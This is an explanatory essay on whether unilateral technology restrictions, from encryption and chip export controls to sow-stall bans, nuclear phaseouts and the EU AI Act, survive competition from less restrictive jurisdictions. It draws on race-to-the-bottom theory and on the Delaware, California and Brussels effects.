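# Do unilateral technology restrictions survive competition from less restrictive jurisdictions?

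## Unilateral restrictions, competitive pressure and what counts as survival

A unilateral technology restriction is a legal limit on a technology that one jurisdiction adopts without requiring its competitors to do the same. The jurisdiction may be a country, a state within a federation, or a bloc such as the European Union. Governments have placed such limits on encryption software, genetically modified crops, research on human embryos, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They have done so for safety, on ethical grounds, or to keep a military advantage.

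Competitive pressure is the disadvantage a government faces, whatever its motive, when it restricts a technology and other governments do not. Its firms may lose orders to foreign rivals, its scientists may leave, or a hostile neighbour may field a weapon that its own army lacks. Some scholars and many firms expect this pressure to weaken restrictions, in the extreme through a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions loosen their rules in turn to attract or keep mobile business. Others point to strict rules that lasted, and even spread, because foreign producers wanted access to the large market that imposed them. They call this the California effect or, where the large market is the EU, the Brussels effect.

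A restriction can be unilateral even when many countries have adopted it. Dozens of countries forbid cloning human beings, but a national ban leaves other countries free to allow it, and a clinic determined to do it could operate in any country that does.

### Four kinds of restriction

An export ban stops domestic firms from supplying a technology to foreign buyers, or requires a government licence for each sale, but people at home can still use it. A market-access rule, such as a limit on car exhaust, applies to every product sold in the jurisdiction, wherever it was made. A production ban covers only activity inside the jurisdiction, such as growing a crop or running a reactor, so residents may still import the product unless another law forbids it. A research limit also applies only inside the jurisdiction, but it covers experiments rather than commercial output. It may forbid the work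 or only withhold public money, in which case private laboratories can continue.

Competition affects these rules very differently. *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy* (Holzinger and Knill 2004) contrasts two kinds of pollution rule. If a government limits sulphur dioxide from large combustion plants, its steelmakers must pay for filters, while foreign steelmakers without such limits can sell into the same market at lower cost. This gives the government a reason to relax the limit. A car-emission standard applies to domestic and imported cars alike, so domestic carmakers lose nothing to imports. Holzinger and Knill expected such standards to converge upwards if the government could lawfully keep out non-complying goods and firms valued a single standard more than the savings from a laxer one. Their theory does not deal with export bans, but by the same logic these look the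 most exposed to competition, because they restrict domestic sellers in markets where foreign sellers are free to sell.

A law can impose more than one kind of restriction. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops, for instance, govern both what farmers may plant and what traders may import.

### How competitors exert pressure

Competition puts pressure on a unilateral restriction most directly through lost sales. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the strict export rules that it applies to weapons. An article in The Space Review, an online magazine, estimated the resulting losses of American satellite makers at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion. The European manufacturer Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" spacecraft, and its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. However, the loss estimate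 draws on conversations with satellite executives, who had an interest in looser rules, and Alcatel's gain is measured from a year before the rules changed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that people often overstate the effect of ITAR-free satellites. For semiconductors, *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study of American controls on sales to China, matched the controls with monthly exports of the same products and found that they reduced American chip exports. Some of that reduction is intended, but lost sales become competitive pressure when a foreign supplier fills the orders.

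Firms can also avoid strict rules by moving an activity to a laxer jurisdiction, which is called regulatory arbitrage. In December 2016 California's motor vehicle regulator revoked the registration of 16 self-driving Uber test cars that lacked the required permits. The next day, as Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, the company put the cars on trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit. Moving was unusually easy in this case because a small test fleet, unlike a chip factory, fits on a few trucks. A regulatory race also requires a government to set its rules in order to influence such moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, a survey of research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking law, found the two together only rarely.

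Researchers, like firms, may move. A biologist whose government forbids her experiment can take a post in a country that allows it, and bring her knowledge with her. In AI, claims about such departures have so far come largely from companies with a stake in the matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules, traces the argument through industry testimony about a "brain drain" of founders and firms to the United States, Dubai and other places with a reputation for welcoming innovation. Such testimony is a forecast and doesn't include a count of people who have actually left.

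Cheaper foreign inputs put pressure on a production ban even if no domestic firm relocates. In 1999 the United Kingdom banned farmers from keeping breeding sows in tethers or close-confinement stalls, years before most of the EU. Meat processors could still buy from Denmark and the Netherlands. Between 1997 and 2007 the British pig herd shrank by about 40% while imports rose, according to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009). The committee called the early ban "a significant factor in driving many farms out of business".

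It is harder to tell how significant the ban was, because a price slump in 1998, swine fever, foot and mouth disease and expensive feed all hit the same farmers within a decade. The industry body put the ban's running cost at 6.4 pence per kilogram of meat, while animal welfare groups put it at 2 pence or nothing. In 2007 farmers received about £1.10 per kilogram for pigs that cost them £1.44 to produce, so even on the industry's estimate the running cost accounts for less than a fifth of that year's loss. That excludes the capital cost of conversion, which the government had expected to be about £9 million across the industry but a trade magazine later estimated at £323 million.

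Security rivalry can put pressure on a restriction even without trade. Finland belonged to the Ottawa Convention, the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, but Russia did not. In the *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* on leaving the treaty, Stubb cited the long border with Russia and the way Russia wages war. He also said that Finland faced no immediate military threat, so the government was acting on a harm it feared but had not yet suffered. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, gave 10 January 2026 as the exit date and affirmed that the country still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims. The treaty was not a unilateral rule, but it worked like one for Finland because it did not bind Russia, whose army mattered most to Finland's security.

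Holzinger and Knill expected commercial competition to put pressure on a rule only among market economies that trade freely with one another, and only if the rule changes the competitive position of the industries concerned. A rule that costs companies little, or a costly one in an industry protected by a trade barrier, may face hardly any pressure.

### Kept, narrowed, delayed, repealed

A government under pressure can keep a restriction in full, narrow its scope, delay its start, or repeal it. Political scientists often group several of these outcomes together. *Dismantling public policy* (Bauer, 2012) uses "dismantling" for anything from a cut to complete removal. The finer division matters here because narrowing a rule to save it is quite different from giving up on it.

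The outcomes can overlap, as when EU lawmakers delayed one part of the AI Act, lightened another and tightened a third. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products. A 2026 amendment moved the start of those duties to December 2027 for the listed areas and to August 2028 for the rest, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). It also simplified obligations for smaller organisations and added restrictions on harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), a summary from the research project ALFIE. Raposo, a critic who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that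 Brussels had only bought time. A delay leaves the text of a duty intact, but until the new date firms are as free of that duty as if lawmakers had repealed it.

Whether a restriction survives also depends on whether one counts the statute or the controls. In January 2013 Congress repealed the 1999 satellite legislation, and that May the Office of Space Commerce, a federal agency, announced proposals to transfer certain satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The government still controlled the exports, so the restriction survived in a narrower form. Looser rules followed in 2014, but CSIS offers explanations for them other than lost business. More generally, when a rule falls after an industry has complained about it, the order of events does not establish the cause.

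A restriction can also remain in law without restricting anyone, for example if every applicant gets a licence. Repeal usually takes a public vote, but an official may be able to grant exemptions, issue generous licences or cut the inspection budget without one. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, a study of EU environmental policy, argued that non-legislative acts can change a policy's real impact after it has left the legislature. Lenschow and colleagues (2020) likewise advised scholars to examine implementing measures and patterns of enforcement, where the subtler shifts appear. A rule should count as kept only if its wording is intact, its exceptions have not widened and its enforcement has not weakened.

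A rule that lasts may still be a bad one. *When the Dismantling of an Ineffective Policy Becomes Increasingly Costly* (Bernauer and Knill, 2012) examines one such case, a German waste policy. Firms and public bodies build equipment, contracts and careers around a rule, and undoing it can end up costing more than keeping it. This lock-in can hold a restriction in place after its supporters have lost the argument. A sensible restriction may also fall because rivals made it too expensive for one government to maintain.

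### The law, the aim at home and the effect in the world

Arguments about whether a restriction "worked" tend to conflate whether the rule stays in law, whether it achieves its aim at home, and whether it changes what happens worldwide. These three questions have different answers for Britain's sow-stall ban.

Britain's ban on sow stalls was still law ten years later, and the Commons committee found that British farmers generally did not want to go back to stalls. The ban changed how those farmers housed their sows, though there were far fewer British pigs left to benefit.

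British meals changed much less. The industry body estimated that 66% of imported pig meat came from animals reared in ways that were illegal in Britain, while the retailers' association put the share at roughly 50%. Over half of the pork that Britons ate was imported, so at least a quarter to a third of the total came from methods forbidden to British farmers. In March 1999 a minister, Jeff Rooker, told Parliament that banning such imports would breach the country's EU and World Trade Organization obligations (Hansard, 1999). The ban therefore continued to apply only to production in Britain, whereas a market-access rule would also have covered Danish bacon.

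The effect abroad was partial. Some British retailers contractually required farms in Denmark and elsewhere to meet British standards when rearing pigs for the British market. EU law also banned stalls from 2013, except in the first four weeks after mating. The EU ban came after Britain's, which suggests that Britain's example had some influence but does not prove it.

An export ban can have little effect even when domestic firms fully obey it, because foreign buyers may get the same item from a supplier abroad. The existence of such suppliers is called foreign availability. The United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) includes a congressional finding that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. It also requires officials to have a process for judging whether a foreign item is comparable enough in quality and plentiful enough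 to make a control ineffective. Neither provision makes a control lapse automatically, so an ineffective one can stay in force for years.

The answer therefore depends partly on whether a study examines policies or their results. Holzinger and Knill limited their theory to the policies that governments adopt, because so many other things affect results during implementation. Their argument about downward pressure thus concerns the wording of laws and can't be used to judge whether the air got cleaner.

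Most of the evidence on how such rules fare comes from ten restrictions or groups of restrictions. The outcomes in the table cover only their legal status as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Technology | Kind of restriction | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong encryption | Export ban | 1990s to 2000 | Narrowed |
| European Union | Genetically modified crops | Market-access rule and production ban | From 1990 | Largely kept |
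| United States | Embryonic stem cells | Research limit (federal funding) | 2001 to 2009 | Repealed |
| Many countries | Human cloning and heritable genome editing | Research limit and production ban | From the 1990s | Kept |
| Germany | Nuclear power | Production ban | 2002 to 2023 | Kept, after delays |
| Belgium | Nuclear power | Production ban | 2003 to 2025 | Repealed |
| European Union | AI systems and models | Market-access rule | From 2024 | Partly delayed |
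| American states | AI systems and models | Mostly market-access rules | From 2024 | Mixed |
| South Korea | AI systems and models | Market-access rule | In force from 2026 | Kept, fines delayed |
| United States | AI chips | Export ban | From 2022 | Narrowed |

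## The case that competition wears restrictions down

In 1933 the American Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that states had competed to charter companies by advertising low costs and undemanding laws, in a race that was "one not of diligence but of laxity". Northern industrial states similarly held back from restricting child labour because factories might move to the South, where it remained legal. The eventual remedy was a national minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) recounts both episodes as background to a study of environmental law.

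Lawyers and economists who expect a race to the bottom don't need to assume that governments want lax rules. A government may give up a restriction that both it and its voters want, because the restriction has greater drawbacks when a neighbour doesn't impose it.

### A game with two jurisdictions

Suppose two jurisdictions each decide whether to restrict a technology, and a number measures how well each does. Each gets 3 if both restrict and 2 if neither does. If only one restricts, it gets 1 and its lax rival gets 4, because business moves to the rival.

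If its rival restricts, a jurisdiction gets 3 points by restricting too and 4 by staying lax. If its rival is lax, it gets 1 point by restricting and 2 by staying lax. Staying lax is better by one point either way, so both governments do it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government that restricts alone only drops from 2 to 1, so the traditional remedy is a rule that binds both.

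Now add 2 to a jurisdiction's payoff whenever it restricts, for harm that it avoids at home regardless of what its rival does.

| A jurisdiction's choice | Payoff if the rival restricts | Payoff if the rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Stay lax | 4 | 2 |
| Restrict | 3 | 1 |
| Restrict, counting harm avoided at home | 5 | 3 |

Restricting now scores one point higher than not restricting in both columns. A lone restricter still does worse than its rival, 3 against 4, and its firms can truthfully complain that they are losing business. But it would get only 2 if it loosened its rule. Competitive pressure can therefore be real without giving a government a good reason to loosen its restrictions.

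With these numbers, any benefit at home greater than 1 reverses the choice. The dispute is therefore about the size of the two payoffs, how much business would move and how much harm the rule prevents at home. People who expect restrictions to fall think that a lot of business would move, or that officials underestimate the harm the rule prevents.

### The Delaware effect

Company law is the model case because a company can change the law that governs it without moving staff or machinery. An American company takes its charter from one state, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders, even if its factories are elsewhere. In 1896 New Jersey loosened its company law to attract business, and Delaware followed in 1899. At first New Jersey attracted most of the large companies.

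In 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey passed seven restrictive statutes known as the Seven Sisters. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) says these set off an exodus of corporations, and that Delaware replaced New Jersey as their favoured home. New Jersey repealed the laws less than five years later, but *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015), a post on a company-law blog, says that by then "the damage had been done". The loosening of rules to attract businesses that can move became known as the Delaware effect.

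New Jersey had little reason to hold out, because charters bring tax revenue to a state while much of the harm from lax company law falls on shareholders and customers in other states. In the terms of the game, the benefit of strict law at home was probably nearer 0 than 2. Even in this favourable case, many companies stayed in their home states. In the early 2000s, about half of publicly traded American companies were chartered outside Delaware, the vast majority of them in the state where they had their headquarters.

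Scholars broadly agree that this race loosened the rules, but they disagree about whether it did harm. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that states were favouring managers at the expense of shareholders, and called for a federal minimum standard. Ralph Winter, also a law professor and later a judge, replied that markets would punish bad law. A company whose charter hurt shareholders would struggle to raise capital, and its falling share price would invite a takeover. States would therefore compete to offer rules that investors valued. Roberta Romano, another supporter of state competition, later called the empirical studies "compelling evidence that competition benefits investors".

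Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, argued that the studies showed much less than supporters of state competition claimed. The link between a Delaware charter and a higher company value was not robust, and because companies choose where to incorporate, those in Delaware may have differed from the rest to begin with. Even if a Delaware charter did raise a company's value, that would not prove that competition had improved corporate law. Competition might have pushed every state towards serving the interests of managers, with Delaware's law still better than the others'.

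They also reported that states with more laws against hostile takeovers did better at attracting and keeping companies. These laws restrict bidders and protect managers' jobs, so here competition rewarded additional restrictions. The people who can move a business usually want looser rules, but when they want stricter ones, competition encourages stricter rules.

Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that the chief pressure on Delaware came from the federal government, which could take over any important issue that Delaware mishandled. He doubted that other states were Delaware's main rivals. Countries have no government above them, so competition between countries lacks that check.

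### Why officials may give up too much

Much of the harm from pollution falls on the jurisdiction that allows it, so in theory competition should weaken environmental rules less than company law. Swire argued that it might weaken them anyway. He distinguished a race to laxity, which ends in looser rules, from a race to undesirability, which ends in worse results. Richard Revesz, a law professor, expected competition to produce looser rules but not worse results.

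In the traditional story, which Revesz describes but rejects, two states start with an ideal environmental standard of, say, seven on a ten-point scale. One lowers its standard to attract factories, and the other follows. Both end at four, with dirtier air and the same total number of factories as before. Revesz answered with a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which a state accepts more pollution only as long as its residents value the extra wages more than the clean air they lose. In that model, competition loosens the rules only as far as residents want.

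Swire accepted the logic of the model but challenged its assumptions. Pollution crosses borders, so a state can keep the jobs while some of the smoke harms its neighbour. Officials also find the costs of a rule much easier to see than its benefits. A firm that has to install a pollution filter pays for it immediately and has every reason to lobby, while the benefit builds up over many years, perhaps as a slightly lower risk of cancer for people who never learn that the rule protected them. A government may therefore gain 2 from a restriction, perceive less than 1, and choose laxity by mistake.

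Bargaining also tends to weaken rules. A firm can calculate fairly accurately how strict a rule it would tolerate before leaving, while a state has only a vague idea of what cleaner air is worth. The firm will go elsewhere if the state demands too much, but if the state demands too little, the firm will accept at once and voters are unlikely to notice the error. Swire added that the perception of a prisoner's dilemma may matter more than a real one. Officials may loosen a rule because they wrongly believe that competition forces them to, or may claim to believe this as a respectable excuse for favouring industry.

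Swire was reasoning about incentives and did not measure how often states had behaved this way. He also admitted that his theory made it hard to see how environmental laws ever passed, although a great many had. He tentatively suggested that disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill occasionally make the benefits of regulation as visible as its costs. Neighbours of a proposed waste dump can likewise defeat it, even when the wider region would benefit, because they can easily see how it would harm them. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found full regulatory races only rarely in their survey, which is another reason not to treat Swire's mechanism as the norm.

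### Arbitrage and capture in AI regulation

Firms can change the payoffs as well as react to them. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models this as a game in three steps. A government first regulates conduct inside its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates this evasion or extends its law to activity abroad.

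Google used the second step when it built Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully defended the scanning as fair use, and offered the service in Europe without incurring European copyright liability for the copying. Such arbitrage is easy with digital products because they don't have to pass through a port where officials could seize them.

Governments can respond, though. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is relatively rare, partly because firms anticipate this kind of response. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers whose systems affect the EU market. But it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers the training of models abroad, so developers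 still have a reason to train outside the EU.

Restrictions fare worse in the model once firms can also influence the laxer government. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. A firm that relocates brings jobs and exports, which encourages its new host to loosen its rules further while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies and led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. This kind of capture raises the model's reward for being the lax rival above 4.

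Worldwide, they see four possible outcomes:

- Countries keep different local rules and put up with some arbitrage.
- Governments harmonise their rules because the differences have become too costly.
- Firms adopt the strict standard of one large market everywhere, which is the Brussels effect.
- Each country insists on its own rules whatever the cost, and firms build separate products or leave.

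The result depends mainly on how far governments' preferences diverge and how much firms save by selling one product everywhere. For AI, the three authors expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments consider the technology too important to let others set the rules. They call a race to the bottom a risk and say it has begun to appear in campaigns against privacy protection and AI safety laws. Their main forecast, fragmentation, gives less support than their mechanisms do to the view that competition wears restrictions down, because a strict rule can survive in a fragmented world.

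Firms can also apply pressure by withholding products or leaving a market. Apple and Meta held back new AI models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. An article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, argues that when AI firms leave a country because compliance is too complex, its consumers and businesses lose access to a source of innovation, and the losses grow over time. It attributes the problem to differences between countries' rules, not to regulation itself. Withdrawal exposes even a market-access rule to competitive pressure, because voters may resent going without a product that people elsewhere can use.

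### "A rival will build it anyway"

European versions of the argument mostly concern economic growth. The Draghi report, a 2024 study of European competitiveness for the president of the European Commission, criticised the AI Act and the EU's data protection law as too complex and restrictive. According to Lancieri and colleagues, it called for reform to protect Europe's place in a "global AI competition" with "winner takes most dynamics". If that description is right, a jurisdiction that restricts AI alone may not only lose sales but also be unable to catch up later.

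Industry groups give similar warnings. ACT's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that if American policymakers copy the EU's approach to digital markets, "capital and talent will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions". FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an opinion piece from an investment forum's institute, says the AI Act may have hampered innovation without preventing the real harms. It notes that the EU itself reported a tangible burden on AI start-ups. But it also cites a reply from Bruegel, a European think tank, that digital regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of Europe's decline in research and development, because that decline developed over decades.

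The argument in Washington is largely about China. Vice President J.D. Vance said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it. While the proposal was pending, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold wrote in a shorter article that such measures might encourage companies to move to the United States, which would make it harder for other countries to maintain stricter rules.

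Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the security case most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China would sign an AI agreement and then cheat, while American courts and agencies would hold American firms to it. Inspectors could not detect the cheating, they say, because the same model can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They conclude that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to stay ahead. They are arguing against a treaty, but their reasoning applies even more strongly to a unilateral limit, because the rival has not promised to limit anything.

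Yet Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to impose strict export controls on chips, software and cloud access. Their position is consistent if, as they assume, America and its allies still control the inputs that China needs. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. The claim that a rival will build the technology anyway therefore depends on foreign availability, and it is stronger for some items than for others.

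Critics reply that talk of a race is itself used to defeat safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The paper also disputes the strategic benefit of dropping safeguards. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way may disappear within months while the added danger remains.

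That figure also supports the other side, because if AI capabilities spread so quickly, a country that forbids its own firms to develop something has less hope of preventing others from developing it. The critics' stronger argument is about motive and resembles Swire's point about perception. It challenges the justification for loosening rules but does not imply that the rules will last. If companies can persuade officials that there is a race, officials may remove safeguards whether or not the race is real.

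### What should happen if this view is right

If competition wears restrictions down, we would expect governments to repeal them early wherever rivals are laxer and business is mobile. New Jersey repealed its restrictions in less than five years, which gives a rough idea of what "early" means. Export bans would end soonest where foreign suppliers can fill the orders, as seems to have happened with American cryptography controls. Governments would drop research limits once scientists could easily do the same work abroad. On this view, the EU's delay of its high-risk AI duties is probably a first step towards abandoning them.

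If competition wears restrictions down, rules on activities that cannot easily move should last longer. But if officials believe, even wrongly, that such an activity will leave, those rules should also fall early. The view would be hardest to reconcile with restrictions that governments keep for decades while less restrictive rivals compete for the same mobile firms or researchers.

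## The case that restrictions last and sometimes spread

American legal scholars are far more likely than economists and political scientists to accept that races to the bottom happen. Willborn (2014), in *Labor Law and the Race to the Bottom*, looked at articles published since 2001. About 85% of the labour-law articles that discussed such races accepted the idea, most of them uncritically, while 70% of the articles in economics and political science were sceptical.

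Sceptics mainly argue that races rarely happen. People who expect restrictions to last add that large markets can keep strict rules and spread them to other countries, and that governments and scientists have given up tempting technologies more often than most people remember.

### Why races are rare

In 2008 Congressman Barney Frank, who later helped draft the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, told a conference that businesses were good at fighting proposed rules by saying the cost would force them to move. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux asked whether he and his colleagues had any way to assess those threats. Frank replied that they needed scholars' help with such questions. Lamoreaux writes in *Antitrust Regulation* that this exchange led her and Bruce Carruthers to write their survey of regulatory races.

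A regulatory race requires firms that move because of rules and governments that set rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux rarely found both together. If firms move but governments don't react, there is arbitrage but no race. A government that loosens rules when no firm would have left has given in to lobbying or made a mistake.

Politics within each jurisdiction shaped rules more than regulatory races between jurisdictions did. It usually produced lasting differences between their rules, much as the economist Charles Tiebout had predicted when he argued that people settle where the local mix of taxes and services suits them. When rules became more alike, it was more often because governments had agreed to harmonise them or had copied one another than because of a race.

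By the early twentieth century, some American states had stepped up enforcement of their laws against monopolies even though a few north-eastern states had stopped enforcing theirs, according to Lamoreaux's later work on antitrust law. Enforcement increased especially on the plains, where farmers had more political strength and big business had less. Historians had taken the north-eastern states as typical. Lamoreaux also disputes the model case of a race to the bottom, calling the usual account of New Jersey's competition for company charters "to say the least, overstated".

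Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, concluded from research on trade, tax, welfare and the environment that regulation was not a major factor in where firms chose to operate, and that governments had little interest in prolonged regulatory competition. He quotes a review of environmental rules which found that "regulations do not matter to site choice".

A firm deciding whether to leave a strict jurisdiction compares whole packages of taxes, courts, suppliers, skilled workers and access to customers, and one strict rule rarely outweighs the rest. A multinational may also find it cheaper to run every plant to the strictest standard it faces than to design each one separately. Radaelli cites evidence that German and American companies applied their home environmental standards in developing countries.

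Governments held back from competitive deregulation even where conditions favoured it. Under the EU's principle of mutual recognition, a member state generally has to admit what another member state has lawfully approved, so firms from a country with lax rules can sell in one with strict rules. Yet a study of insurance and road haulage in France and Germany found very little competition between national rules. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne disputed the general picture, documenting cases of competitive deregulation in Europe and policies that they thought would have been stricter without such competition. Radaelli accepted that such cases exist but concluded that both markets and governments are "stickier" than they are in models of regulatory races.

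Firms sometimes choose a location because of its laws. In *Laws of Attraction*, Rao, Yue and Ingram (2011) studied where Walmart put new shops along the borders between American states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which let employees at unionised firms refuse to join the union or pay its dues. They compared 3,179 places within 25 miles of these borders, because towns on either side should otherwise be similar. Walmart was more likely to propose shops on the right-to-work side, and more likely to open them there despite protests.

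Walmart had little to fear from unions, so Rao and colleagues think the company took the laws as a sign that a state would side with business against protesters. The study is good evidence for the first of the two conditions, but it does not test the second, because Rao and colleagues did not examine whether any state changed its laws to attract Walmart. A new shop is also much easier to move a few miles than a working factory.

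There are two better reasons not to rely too heavily on the rarity of races. First, a study of existing rules will miss those that governments never adopted because firms threatened to leave, and Frank's remark suggests that such threats work. Second, most of the research concerns rules that raise a business's costs. A manufacturer might well move if a ban on its product left it with nothing to sell, even if it would stay under a pollution limit that may add only a little to its costs.

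### The pull of the middle

Competition may also make jurisdictions' laws more alike without making them all lax. In *The Race to the Middle*, Magnuson (2020) argues that American states tend to adopt the laws that many other states already have. A state that copies an established law can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies like rules they already know, and compatible rules make it easier to operate across state lines. A state with mainstream laws is also less likely to provoke the federal government into taking over.

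Magnuson doesn't think the middle is necessarily good. A mediocre law that most states have adopted can crowd out a better one that few have tried, and states that copy one another experiment less. People and companies also gain less by moving if every state has similar laws.

Under Magnuson's theory, a unilateral restriction is most vulnerable in its early years, because a government that restricts a technology alone is by definition far from the middle. Three of his four pressures would push it to loosen the rule even if no firm threatened to leave. (The fourth, fear of federal intervention, has no equivalent between countries.) Once enough other governments have copied the restriction, the same pressures help keep it in place, so a restriction is much safer if it spreads.

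### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel described the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). The name refers to California's limits on car exhaust, which were stricter than the federal limits.

Suppose California tightens its limit on car emissions. Carmakers can't escape the limit by moving their factories, because it covers every car sold in the state, and the market is too large for most of them to abandon. Once a company has paid to develop a cleaner engine, it has a reason to want the same limit elsewhere, because that would impose the cost on rivals that never sold cars in California. It may then lobby alongside environmentalists. Political scientists call this a "Baptist-bootlegger" coalition, after the preachers and illegal sellers who both gained from bans on alcohol. Governments elsewhere may also tighten their rules so that their own carmakers keep access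 to California's market.

Exhaust rules spread widely. The United States set standards for carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons in 1970, and Japan and European countries soon followed. Eri Saikawa, an environmental scientist, counted 65 countries that had chosen to regulate car emissions, 34 of them developing countries, according to a 2013 report in Reason magazine. But we can't tell from the count why they did so. A country with smoggy cities has its own reasons to limit exhaust, and can copy a rule that seems to work.

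Copying may explain more than trade does. Radaelli describes a survey by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos of thirteen areas of global business regulation. Standards had risen in many areas, including workplace safety, the environment and money laundering, but governments had deregulated competitively in others, such as air transport and telecommunications. The most important mechanism overall was "modelling", in which governments imitate and adapt one another's rules. Radaelli judges that the evidence favours Vogel's account over the race to the bottom, but he warns against reading Vogel as predicting a general race to the top, because the effect depends on particular conditions.

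### Bradford's five conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford set out such conditions for the European Union. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, summarises the five of them:

- The EU market must be large enough that firms want to be in it.
- The EU must have the officials and expertise to write its rules and enforce them.
- Its rules must be strict enough that a firm which meets them will usually satisfy other countries too.
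- The target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning that it doesn't shrink or go elsewhere in response. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules are, but capital can leave.
- Firms must be unable, or find it too expensive, to make one version of the product for the EU and another for everyone else.

If all five conditions hold, firms choose to follow EU rules worldwide, which is the de facto Brussels effect. Those firms may then lobby other governments to adopt similar laws, so that local rivals face the same costs. The effect becomes de jure when those governments adopt the laws, and the EU needs no treaty or sanctions at either stage.

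The contracts that held some Danish pig farms to Britain's sow-stall rules worked much like a market-access rule for those farms, but the last condition was missing. The contracts covered only pigs reared for Britain, and a farm can house some sows in groups and others in stalls. The contracts therefore gave Danish farmers no reason to change how they reared pigs for Germany. A carmaker, by contrast, would have to design and build a second engine to follow different rules in different markets.

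However, a rule can survive without spreading. If firms make a separate product for a strict market, the rule doesn't change what they sell elsewhere, but it still binds everything sold in that market. Making separate products may even ease the pressure on the rule, since domestic firms can sell a cheaper version abroad and lose no foreign orders. A restriction therefore needs fewer conditions to last at home than to spread. To last, it needs a market that firms won't abandon, officials who can enforce the rule, and customers who can't easily buy elsewhere.

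Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argued that markets, other states and international institutions "can do little to constrain" the EU's regulatory power. Almada is more cautious. The firms that are supposed to carry EU standards abroad may fight them instead, especially if they can sell different versions of their products in different markets. Other governments may deliberately avoid the EU's model because they want their own. The American government may also push back, and in February 2025 President Trump issued an order against foreign fines and penalties that he considered unfair to American companies. Bradford's conditions mostly concern firms and markets, so they don't help much in predicting how the EU would respond to threats from another government.

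The argument also covers only some restrictions. Neither an export ban nor a limit on what a country's own scientists may do gives foreign buyers a reason to follow that country's rules. The effect could help the EU's crop rules and the AI laws of the EU, the American states and South Korea, but not American controls on cryptography or chips, limits on stem cell research, or nuclear phaseouts.

### Technologies that people gave up

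Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks history contains a great many useful technologies that someone could have built and didn't. There would be few if competition always overcame restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog, his examples range from weapons to transport. Governments started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. In a separate comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more investigation.

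Maas expects even a long list of rejected technologies to be incomplete. People tend to remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed to stop them, while rejected designs get little attention and may never have been recorded. In some cases, nobody today has reason to suspect that the technology was ever a serious option. Hindsight also changes how people explain the known cases. When a government rejects a technology because of its risks, later observers may assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have worked.

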